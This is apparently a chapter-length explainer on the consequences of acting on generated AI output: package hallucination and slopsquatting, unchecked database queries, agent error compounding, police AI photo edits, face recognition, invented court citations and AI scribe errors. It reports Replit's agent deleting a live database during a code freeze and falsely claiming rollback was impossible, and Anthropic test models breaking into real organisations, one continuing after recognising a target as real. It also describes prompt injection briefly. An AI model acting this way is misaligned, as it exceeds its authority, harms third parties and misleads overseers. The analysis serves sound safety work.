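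Multiplying the rates assumes that each safeguard fails independently. That is doubtful if developers train the generator and the filter on the same examples of bad outputs, because the bad answers the generator still gives after training are then likely to be ones the filter misses too. If the filter caught only half of the 68, 34 would get through instead of fewer than one. Human reviewers can miss the same things. Just Eat had a person check every generated picture, according to The Journal's *JustEat apologises for AI-generated slop after bizarre takeaway pictures found*, yet a picture of smoked cod topped with what looked like loose flour still appeared on a menu.

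Each added safeguard also blocks more good answers. With only 68 bad answers left in a million, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of good ones would block about 10,000 of them to stop 67 bad ones. An operator can block fewer good answers by running the filter only where bad answers are most likely. For example, if nearly all the dangerous answers concern medicines, and questions about medicines make up 1% of the traffic, the filter would block about 100 good answers instead of 10,000.

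Even a very low rate produces many bad outputs if enough people use the system. At a rate of 0.68 per million, a service that gives a billion answers would release about 680 bad ones. Raghavan wrote in 2024 that he could not promise Gemini would never give embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results. He promised only that Google would act whenever it identified a problem.

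## What happens when programs act on generated output

Google could withdraw Gemini's bad pictures after people complained. Withdrawing an output is harder when a program acts on it, because the action may be complete before anyone has read the text. Engineers now connect language models to databases, payment systems and command lines, which carry out the model's text as queries, payments or commands. Engineers call the system an agent if the model works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing the next.

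An agent may write the same text as a chatbot. For example, either might write `pip install` followed by a name, which is the command to download a package of ready-made Python code. A developer can look up the package before deciding whether to run a chatbot's command, but when an agent writes the command, the computer downloads the package and may run its code within seconds.

### Loud and silent errors

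Some errors are loud, meaning the receiving program cannot use the output and reports a problem. For example, if a model leaves out the closing brace of a JSON record, the program parsing the record rejects it. Other errors are silent because the output is wrong but still usable.

| Generated output | Loud error | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| database query | names a column that does not exist | asks for last year's sales instead of this year's |
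| payment | account number lacks a digit | account belongs to a different supplier |
| command to delete a folder | no such folder | the folder next to it |
| command to install a package | nobody has registered the name | a stranger has registered the name |

Constrained decoding prevents many loud errors but few silent ones. The hotel booking for two guests instead of four was a silent error, and so is any invented value of the right type for a missing tool parameter.

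Agents usually respond to an error message by trying again. This works well when the right answer is likely. Suppose a model names the right package 90% of the time, an unregistered one 9% of the time and a wrong but registered one 1% of the time. If the agent retries until something installs, it installs the right package 99% of the time (90/91). For an obscure task, the three figures might be 10%, 60% and 30%. Retrying then installs the right package 25% of the time and a wrong one, without an error message, 75% of the time. This is rejection sampling in which the installer accepts any name that exists, whether or not it is the right package.

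### Package names that models invent

Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) points out that trying to install such a package may just produce a harmless error. But if somebody has noticed the invented name and registered it, the installer downloads whatever that person uploaded. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It works even when the registry and the installer are functioning correctly.

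Churilov (2026) repeated an earlier study in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* to measure how often recent models invent package names. In the original, Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open models were invented. In April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models the same set of almost 40,000 programming questions.

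| Model | Invented, as a share of packages named | Answers with an invented name | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column of figures and the lowest in the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

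GPT-4 Turbo, the best commercial model in the earlier study, had a rate of 3.59%, so the lower end of the range barely changed in two years. The one open model in the newer test closed the gap with the commercial models, but smaller open models may still do much worse. The true rates may be higher than the table shows, because Spracklen and colleagues published their questions in January 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training. But the models worked without tools, and an agent that can search a registry might invent fewer names.

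These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, dated November 2026. The first three versions gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. They compared names with package lists from 2025, so packages registered later were counted as invented. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because the name used to import a package can differ from the package's own name. For example, a Python program that uses the image package Pillow must contain `import PIL`. For the fourth version, Churilov checked the names in the live registries, using two methods on two consecutive days, and the rates fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 296 names were no longer counted as invented, 189 of which were import names of real packages.

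All five models invented the same 104 names. Earlier versions reported 127, although the stored data contained 139. Of the 35 names later removed, 26 were correct import names. Slightly more than half of the 104 differ from a registered package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials and forum posts, or applied naming conventions too broadly. The overlap makes slopsquatting more effective, because one registered name could reach users of models from four companies. Attackers can't register some of the names, because four are in a part of npm reserved for an existing project and PyPI prohibits certain names.

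By early November, about six months after the tests, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that at least one model had invented, or 1.1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the tests, until the registries removed it.

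Churilov had accidentally uploaded the list of shared names to a public repository in April, which made it possible to test whether publishing names makes people more likely to register them. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each. But the groups were small, and the main comparison could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%.

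These figures give a rough estimate of the risk. Between 2% and 3.4% of answers contained an invented name, and strangers registered 1.1% of the names. If registered names come up as often as the others, a developer who installs every suggested package would install a stranger's package about once in 3,000 or 4,000 answers. At that rate, a million answers would lead to about 300 such installations, though most of the packages may be harmless. The number would be higher if attackers registered the names that models invent most often.

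Raj and Sahu tested two Llama models that people can run on their own computers, using 300 prompts, about a third of them designed to provoke hallucinations. Their program flagged 179 package names as hallucinated, counting repeats, and 90 of these already existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe the existing ones as squats or low-quality lookalikes. However, 54 of the 90 are `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are the import names of well-known packages. These names are correct in an import statement and would fetch something else only in an install command. The classifier that flagged them relied mostly on the number of maintainers and on whether the package linked to its source code, so the flags are not evidence of malware.

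### Generated text as a database query

Text that is harmless on a screen can run as a command when a program passes it to a command line, or as code in a visitor's browser when a program puts it in a web page. Neither requires installing anything. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, covers this in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which describes programs that pass a model's output to other software without checking or cleaning it enough. OWASP distinguishes this weakness from overreliance, in which people trust a model's output too much.

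As a harmless example, imagine a bookshop that lets customers ask about their orders in ordinary language. Customer 1041 asks which books she ordered in May, and the model writes a query in SQL, the usual language for databases:

```
SELECT title FROM orders
WHERE customer = 1041 AND month = 'May'
```

The database returns the title of every order that meets both conditions. If the model leaves out the condition on the customer, the query is still valid SQL, and the database returns the books that all customers ordered in May. The database reports no error, and the customer may notice only that the list is long. A filter for offensive content would not catch the mistake either.

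The consequences are worse if the database also accepts changes. OWASP describes a chat feature in which a user asks for a query that deletes every table. If nothing checks the query before it runs, the database deletes the tables. The instruction can also come from someone other than the user. A model's output depends on all the text it is given, so anyone who writes a web page can hide instructions in it for any model that summarises the page. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

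OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user, whose input could be wrong or hostile. In the bookshop example, the developer could write the query in advance, take the customer number from the login, and let the model supply only the month. The model might still pick the wrong month, but it could no longer show one customer another customer's orders.

OWASP's 2025 list ranked improper output handling fifth and excessive agency sixth. Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that excessive agency rose to third in the 2026 edition and improper output handling fell to tenth. OWASP (2026) says it compared its experts' judgement with thousands of real incidents for the new edition. The ranks are relative, so the fall to tenth does not mean that unchecked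 queries have become rare.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

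According to SaaStr's own account, the deletion was possible because the app used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent could change it directly. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two databases. Lemkin had also declared a "code freeze", during which nothing was to change, and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the prompt, and no part of Replit's system enforced it.

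After the deletion, the agent wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the data, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the claim was probably an ordinary hallucination.

The deletion was a different kind of failure. The command was valid and worked as intended, but the agent had no authority to run it. Checking the agent's statements for accuracy would not have prevented the deletion, and restricting its database access would not have corrected its false claim about the rollback.

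Fortune (2025) also reported the agent's explanation that it had panicked when queries returned no data. The agent generated that explanation too, when someone asked what had gone wrong, and it may be no more reliable than the claim about the rollback. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself and called it unacceptable.

Masad announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own live database, which would probably have prevented this deletion. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a code freeze, because the agent could still change code in its normal mode.

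### Tests that reached real organisations

A year later, false information in a prompt contributed to a more serious failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which its models had to break into the computers of fictional companies to find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Three models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

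Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs led to a break-in. Four of those affected the same organisation, and in them the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a harmful package on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The two organisations Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed anything.

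According to Anthropic, checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic and Irregular did neither carefully enough. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic had removed the safeguards it normally adds to released models to measure what the models could do without them, which made isolating the test machines even more important.

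The models mostly acted on what the prompt told them. If there is no internet, any company a model can reach must be part of the exercise. Asadi and colleagues saw something similar when they told chatbots that a missing image was attached, which made the chatbots more likely to describe it. But the false prompt does not explain everything, because the models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

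- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued each time. In two of them, its written reasoning concluded that the real company must belong to the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation after all. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, perhaps because its training text contained little from that year.
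- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although only after it had broken in.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train a model to act as its developers intend. This is convincing for the periods when the model had no reason to doubt the prompt, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after its own reasoning had identified the system as real. In those runs, the agent relied on a false description of its surroundings and also exceeded its authority, because a test prompt cannot authorise an attack on an outside company. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but also that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The account is Anthropic's own, and when it was published, the company was still discussing an independent review with the evaluation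 organisation METR.

Replit's agent violated a correct instruction, while Anthropic's models mostly acted on a false one. In both cases, people relied on a sentence in a prompt to set a limit that the connection did not enforce.

### How errors add up over many steps

Agents often take dozens or hundreds of steps to finish a task, so even a low error rate per step can make failure likely. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

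| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |

The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can correct its errors. Loud errors are the easiest to correct, because an error message shows the agent that something went wrong. If four fifths of the errors are loud and the agent repairs them all, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Many errors, such as a search that finds nothing useful, are also harmless.

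The estimate is also too pessimistic if errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose half of a model's tasks are familiar and half are unfamiliar, and it succeeds at 99.9% of steps in the familiar ones and 98.1% in the unfamiliar ones. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 90% of the familiar tasks and 15% of the unfamiliar ones, or 53% overall. A user whose tasks are all unfamiliar would get far worse results than these averages suggest.

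The error rate can also rise as a task goes on. In one experiment that Kutomanov reviewed, models followed a rule less reliably as a 50-turn conversation progressed. If an agent's success rate per step fell steadily from 99% to 98% over 100 steps, it would complete the task only 22% of the time.

An early error can cause later ones, for instance when an agent books a hotel in the wrong city and then reserves a restaurant nearby. By the chain rule, the chance of an error-free run depends only on how often each step succeeds when all the earlier ones have, so these later errors don't change it. They do make failed runs more work to fix. A per-step success rate also doesn't measure how much damage errors do, since an agent that gets 99 steps right and wrongly deletes a database at the hundredth still has a success rate of 99%.

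### Training on generated data

Errors can also pass from one model to the next when developers train new models on generated text. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models became worse when each generation learned mainly from the output of the one before, and that rare content disappeared first. They called this model collapse. It begins with sampling, because a fact that makes up one in a thousand statements has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn it. Researchers dispute how far this threatens real models, because developers can keep the older text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that errors stopped accumulating if each generation's output was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Many developers now deliberately train on generated data after removing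 outputs that fail a check, such as programs that do not run or solutions with the wrong final answer. The disagreement is therefore more about how much human text has to remain and how well developers can select the rest than about whether generated data is harmful in itself. Selection works best for code and mathematics, where a program can check the result. It offers less protection against errors such as an invented birthday, which can enter the next model's training data unnoticed.

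## What happens when people and institutions act on generated output

Unlike a package installer, a person can look at a generated picture before acting on it. In September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photo on Facebook of a stolen bass guitar they had recovered. The bass looked too blurry in the original, so a staff member had used an AI tool to improve the picture. The tool put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on a Fender bass. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) describes the incident, based on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ.

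The post valued the bass at $4,299. Readers saw the Squier logo and didn't believe the valuation, and one wrote that the bass was worth only $600. That objection would have been fair if the logo had been real. The manager of a local music store told RNZ which model the bass was, and the police deleted the post after RNZ sent them questions.

Squier sells basses shaped like Fender's, and the lettering on the headstock is one of the few differences visible in a photograph. The blur removed the lettering, and the tool filled the gap with a plausible logo, as image restorers do. The mistake did little harm because the bass itself could be checked. If the edited picture had been the only record, an owner searching for a stolen Fender might have passed over it.

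### Edited photographs of evidence and suspects

Police in Westbrook, Maine, used ChatGPT to add the department's patch to a photograph of seized drugs, and ChatGPT also changed the packaging. According to Police Magazine's *Maine Agency Apologizes for Using AI to Edit Evidence Photo*, people on Facebook noticed the change, which everyone in the department had missed.

In League City, Texas, officers used a design program with AI features to sharpen a blurry booking photograph before releasing it. Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* reports that the department had no formal policy on AI. The department now plans to make sure officers take clear booking photographs, so that there is no reason to edit them.

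Police cannot retake a picture of a suspect they have not identified. The sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, posted an AI-altered image of people connected to a break-in at a speedway, then took it down. Sheriff Drew Robinson said the software could misrepresent people, and his office will now use only unaltered images to identify suspects, according to Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*. Although a blurry photograph may bring in fewer tips, a sharp picture of the wrong face can bring in tips about the wrong person, and someone who knows the real suspect may not recognize them and so not call.

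Police in Leesburg, Virginia, used a generated image more narrowly, to help the public recognise an armed robber's sweatshirt. They had ChatGPT produce a clearer picture of it, cropped out the generated face, and said they would not use the picture as evidence, according to FOX 5 DC's *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect*. They could check the generated version because they already knew from the original image and witness statements that the robber wore a Ravens sweatshirt with a five on it.

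Police in Goodyear, Arizona, have used ChatGPT in two cases to make lifelike pictures of suspects in place of traditional sketches. Neither picture had led to an arrest when Gizmodo published *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated ‘Mugshots’ to Sketch Crime Suspects*. A witness's memory is usually approximate, and a pencil sketch looks approximate too, but a lifelike picture adds pores, lighting and an exact jawline that the witness may never have described.

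### How face recognition treats an invented face

Face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers. ArcFace, a widely used system, produces 512 of them. To compare faces a and b, it calculates the cosine similarity of their lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector. The score runs from −1 to 1. In a police search, the software compares the unknown face with a gallery of known people and returns a list of the most likely matches. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) stresses that such a list is meant to support an investigation, not replace it.

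None of the 512 numbers shows whether a nose was photographed or generated. The software can return the nearest faces in its gallery for any picture it can process as a face. US police departments have submitted artists' sketches, and New York's once used a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because a suspect resembled him. In California, detectives tried to search with a face that the company Parabon NanoLabs had predicted from crime-scene DNA. Parabon's own director of bioinformatics said such predictions cannot identify individuals, according to The Verge Today's *What could go wrong if police run facial recognition*.

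Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, measured how well generated faces match real ones. They had ChatGPT and Gemini replace the medical masks in photographs of 91 US senators with realistic faces, then compared the results with the senators' official portraits. Two ordinary photographs of the same person had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.04 for photographs of two different people of the same sex and race. The generated faces had an average similarity to the portraits of 0.41 with ChatGPT and 0.38 with Gemini.

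Whether 0.41 counts as a match depends on the threshold. Cooper and Farid set thresholds according to how often two different people would be wrongly matched, assuming that scores for different people follow a bell curve. Those scores average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a false match rate of one in a million requires a threshold of about 0.04 + 4.75 × 0.08, or 0.42. About half of the generated faces score below that.

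| False match rate | Unmasked faces that fail to match their owner, ArcFace | The same, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 44.5% |

For ordinary pairs of photographs, the failure rate stayed below 0.01% at every threshold. The false match rate in the first row, 1 in 100, may be tolerable for a small gallery, but in a gallery of a million people it would produce about 10,000 wrong matches. The setting in the last row would produce about one wrong match, but it would miss the right person about half the time, and anyone it listed in those cases would be innocent.

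Chance also affects the result. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, and the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Someone who kept trying could get both a match and a non-match from one photograph. The study compared pairs of pictures and did not search a gallery, so it does not measure how often an invented face leads to a particular wrong name.

A generated face may have led to a false identification in January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Social media users asked Grok to "unmask" the agent, and the resulting face circulated with the name Steve Grove. At least two men with that name received angry messages, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Neither had any connection to the shooting, and journalists later identified the agent as someone else. Cooper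 and Farid write that somebody ran a reverse image search on the generated face, which led to the publisher. But NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), which they cite for this, states that the origin of the name was not immediately clear. Whether or not the generated face was the source of the name, it made the accusation look better founded.

Invented faces can also cast doubt on a correct identification. Cooper and Farid recount that after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, people questioned whether police had arrested the right man because his mugshot did not resemble a widely shared surveillance photograph. That photograph was an AI-enhanced version of a grainy original.

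### Whether sharpening can help a search

Turning faces towards the camera and sharpening them can make face recognition less accurate, even though a blurry face contains more information to work with than a covered one. Norman and Farid (2025) tested this in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* with lineups of six photographs. One showed the same person as a source photograph, and the other five showed the most similar other faces. ArcFace picked the right one 89.5% of the time from the original lineups, but only 77.8% of the time after one program had turned every face in the lineup towards the camera and another had sharpened it.

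The treatment fixed 31.9% of the lineups that had failed, but it spoiled a larger number that had succeeded. Norman and Farid therefore trained a classifier to predict which lineups would fail, and they report an accuracy of 92.8% when they treated only those. That figure is probably too high. A perfect classifier would give 89.5 + 10.5 × 0.319, or 92.8%, but about 8% of the lineups that theirs predicted would fail had succeeded.

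Some newer evidence favours sharpening. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) shows surveillance pictures that a matcher assigned to the wrong person at first, and to the right one after a program adapted to such footage sharpened them. The examples were selected, so they don't give a success rate. The choice of program also mattered a great deal. For one person, the distance between the sharpened face and the reference (smaller means more alike) ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across four programs. An investigator who doesn't know who the suspect is can't tell which of the four pictures is most accurate.

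According to a reference document from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, there is no known research on how widely investigators use generative tools with face recognition. The document cites existing forensic standards that require examiners to base their final opinion on the original image. An investigator could still use a sharpened copy to find candidates, but the examiner would then compare those candidates only with what the camera recorded.

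Face recognition has contributed to wrongful arrests in which no generative model is known to have been involved. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 after software matched his photograph to an image of a suspect, although he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen such arrests in recent years. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a case in which a bank investigator emailed a security camera image to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the image through face recognition and replied with the name of a woman who had been in Oklahoma when the frauds took place in Maryland.

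Nobody appears to have traced a wrongful arrest to a sharpened or invented face, although it is well documented that wrong facial recognition matches have led to arrests and that generated faces differ from the real ones. Such a case would be hard to find if police kept no record of how they had edited a picture before searching with it.

### A court's ruling on enhanced video

Courts have had to decide whether juries may see AI-enhanced video. Joshua Puloka was accused of killing three people at a bar outside Seattle, and his lawyers wanted to show a Snapchat video of the scene that an expert had enhanced with software from Topaz Labs. In 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington's courts apply the Frye test, which requires that the relevant experts generally accept a method. Film-makers use the software widely, but McCullough held that the relevant experts were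 forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. *Artificial . . . evidence?*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris, describes the ruling as widely believed to be the first on AI evidence.

The prosecution's expert testified that the software had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*. By that count, the software generated about 15 of every 16 pixels on the screen. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but it calculates them from their neighbours using a published formula, so another expert can reproduce the picture. The defence's expert could describe the Topaz method only as opaque and proprietary. McCullough, quoted by Gizmodo, feared a "trial within a trial" about how the model worked.

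The ruling is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts. Its reasoning would also allow enhanced video once forensic analysts accept a tool, which would require evidence of how often the tool invents details that matter. Such details can be very small. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) examined an enhanced frame from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti. Officials had disagreed about whether he had brandished a gun. In the enhanced frame, an agent's head and hands were missing, and a leg had merged with a gun on the ground.

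### Invented citations in courts and government

Lawyers have submitted generated text to courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury. In March 2023, his lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to provide copies. They then filed what they presented as excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written.

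In June 2023, Judge Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an opinion ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. The lawyers' main failing was to keep defending the opinions after the airline and the court had questioned them.

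An invented legal citation passes a format check because it includes party names, a court, a year and a page number. Looking it up in a legal database exposes it within minutes. A citation to a real decision that doesn't support the lawyer's claim is harder to catch, because someone has to read the decision.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving such inventions. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and has grown since. It includes only inventions that somebody noticed, so it cannot show what share of filings contain them, and part of the growth may come from more careful checking.

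Other counts are much lower because they use narrower definitions. Willy Seyama, founder of the South African start-up Orkestra, told a conference that he had found 59 high-profile cases of AI hallucination worldwide. Of the 29 from 2025, 14 were in the legal field. ITWeb reports that Seyama also pointed to South Africa's draft National AI Policy Framework, which the government withdrew after readers discovered AI-generated references that nobody could verify. An invented reference removes the stated evidence for a proposal, even if the proposal is right, and gives readers reason to doubt the references they haven't checked.

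Seyama, who is developing a product that checks documents for fabricated facts and citations, recommends several rounds of checking before publication. Much of this advice is sensible, but he also suggests asking the AI tool to fact-check its own output. Schwartz tried a version of that and did not catch the invented cases. Checking against independent sources, which Seyama also recommends, would have exposed them.

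### Clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the note for the patient's file. Transcription can add words that nobody spoke, and the language model that writes the note can introduce further errors. Elham Asgari and colleagues measured the language model's errors in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Doctors compared 450 generated notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence, and classed an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

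| | Invented | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Both problems had low rates per sentence, but a note has many sentences. On average, there was about one major invented statement in every five notes, and major omissions were more than three times as common. These figures combine 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, some much worse than others, so they do not describe any one product. The researchers, several of whom worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe, reported that better prompts considerably reduced major errors.

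Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to notice than false statements. A doctor who reads "the patient takes warfarin" may remember that the patient said no such thing. If the note leaves out an allergy, the doctor has to remember it without a prompt from the text. Reviewing the note immediately should therefore work better than waiting until the end of the day, when the doctor has seen 20 more patients.

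In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care doctors worked in a simulated inbox where four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, they missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The doctors did not know these patients, which made the task harder than reviewing replies to their own patients.

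### What makes human review work better or worse

Passing generated output through more people doesn't help if each relies on the previous one to check it. In Spokane, Washington, detectives made a fake photograph of an officer with a rescued dachshund as a joke. A supervisor believed it was real and passed it on, the police department sent it to the press, and a cropped version appeared in the newspaper. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated images fool Spokane city officials twice in six days* notes that the officer seemed to be carrying a flintlock pistol. If three people each have an even chance of spotting a fake, it gets past all of them one time in eight when they check independently, but half the time when the second and third assume that the first has checked.

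Fluent answers can also lead people away from conclusions they would have reached alone. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also received an introduction to using it. The introduction may have increased their confidence in the tool more than their ability to catch its mistakes.

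Experience partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. All groups gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Each suggestion was a single rating, which is easier to check against the image than a page of text would be.

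Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of a generator's errors as the generator improves. Fewer errors would still get through overall, since the share of all pictures with a missed tool fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. But an operator who tested the reviewers on material full of errors would overestimate the share they catch in normal use.

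Several experiments have helped people detect more errors. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research had people compare cars with the help of a language model that sometimes gave wrong measurements. Participants often accepted the wrong numbers, but they noticed more of them when the program highlighted numbers in which the model had low confidence. Like the stated penalties for wrong answers described earlier, highlighting does not help with errors the model makes with full confidence.

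Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried making people think before they accepted an AI suggestion, for example by having them decide on their own first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions this way than when they were shown an explanation. But they least liked the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its software by user ratings could remove them.

The reviewer's own knowledge also matters. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But when people were better than the AI alone, the combination usually beat both. The Auckland commenters knew what a Squier costs, and the store manager knew which bass it was, so each could find the mistake. The airline's lawyers could check a legal database. A reviewer who has only the generated output can check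 only whether it is plausible, which catches few mistakes because generated output nearly always is.

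## Which checks catch wrong outputs, and at what cost

Automatic checks, like human reviewers, can catch an error only if they have something to compare the output with. A program can compare the output with a format, an outside record, the result of running it, or another model's evaluation.

| Compared with | What goes in | What it catches | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a format | the output and a schema or grammar | a missing bracket, a word where a number belongs | any wrong value of the right type |
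| an outside record | a name or citation and a trusted list | names and citations that do not exist | real ones that are wrong for the purpose |
| an execution | code with tests, or a proof with a formal statement | code that fails a test, a proof with a gap | errors that no test covers, a proof of the wrong statement |
| another model's opinion | the output, the question and sometimes source documents | errors that the second model recognises | errors that both models make |

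Looking up a package name in a registry takes a fraction of a second, but the result can change. Strangers later registered 25 of the names that models invented in Churilov's tests, so a look-up would have rejected those names in spring and accepted them in autumn. A company can instead allow only packages that its staff have approved, but they then have to review each new one.

Tests check only the cases their author thought of. Suppose a model writes a function that identifies leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes all three tests but is wrong about 2100. If the same model also wrote the tests, it may have overlooked the same exception. Proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem by examining every step of a proof. But someone first has to translate the theorem into a formal language, and the checker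 will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

### Why a second model is not an independent check

Many outputs have no record to look up and no test to run, so developers often ask a second model. Suppose that two models each get 4% of questions wrong, and that an error escapes only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens in 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of cases. In general, the share is

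p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. A correlation of 0.2 raises the share from 0.16% to 0.93%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 1.7%, more than ten times the independent figure.

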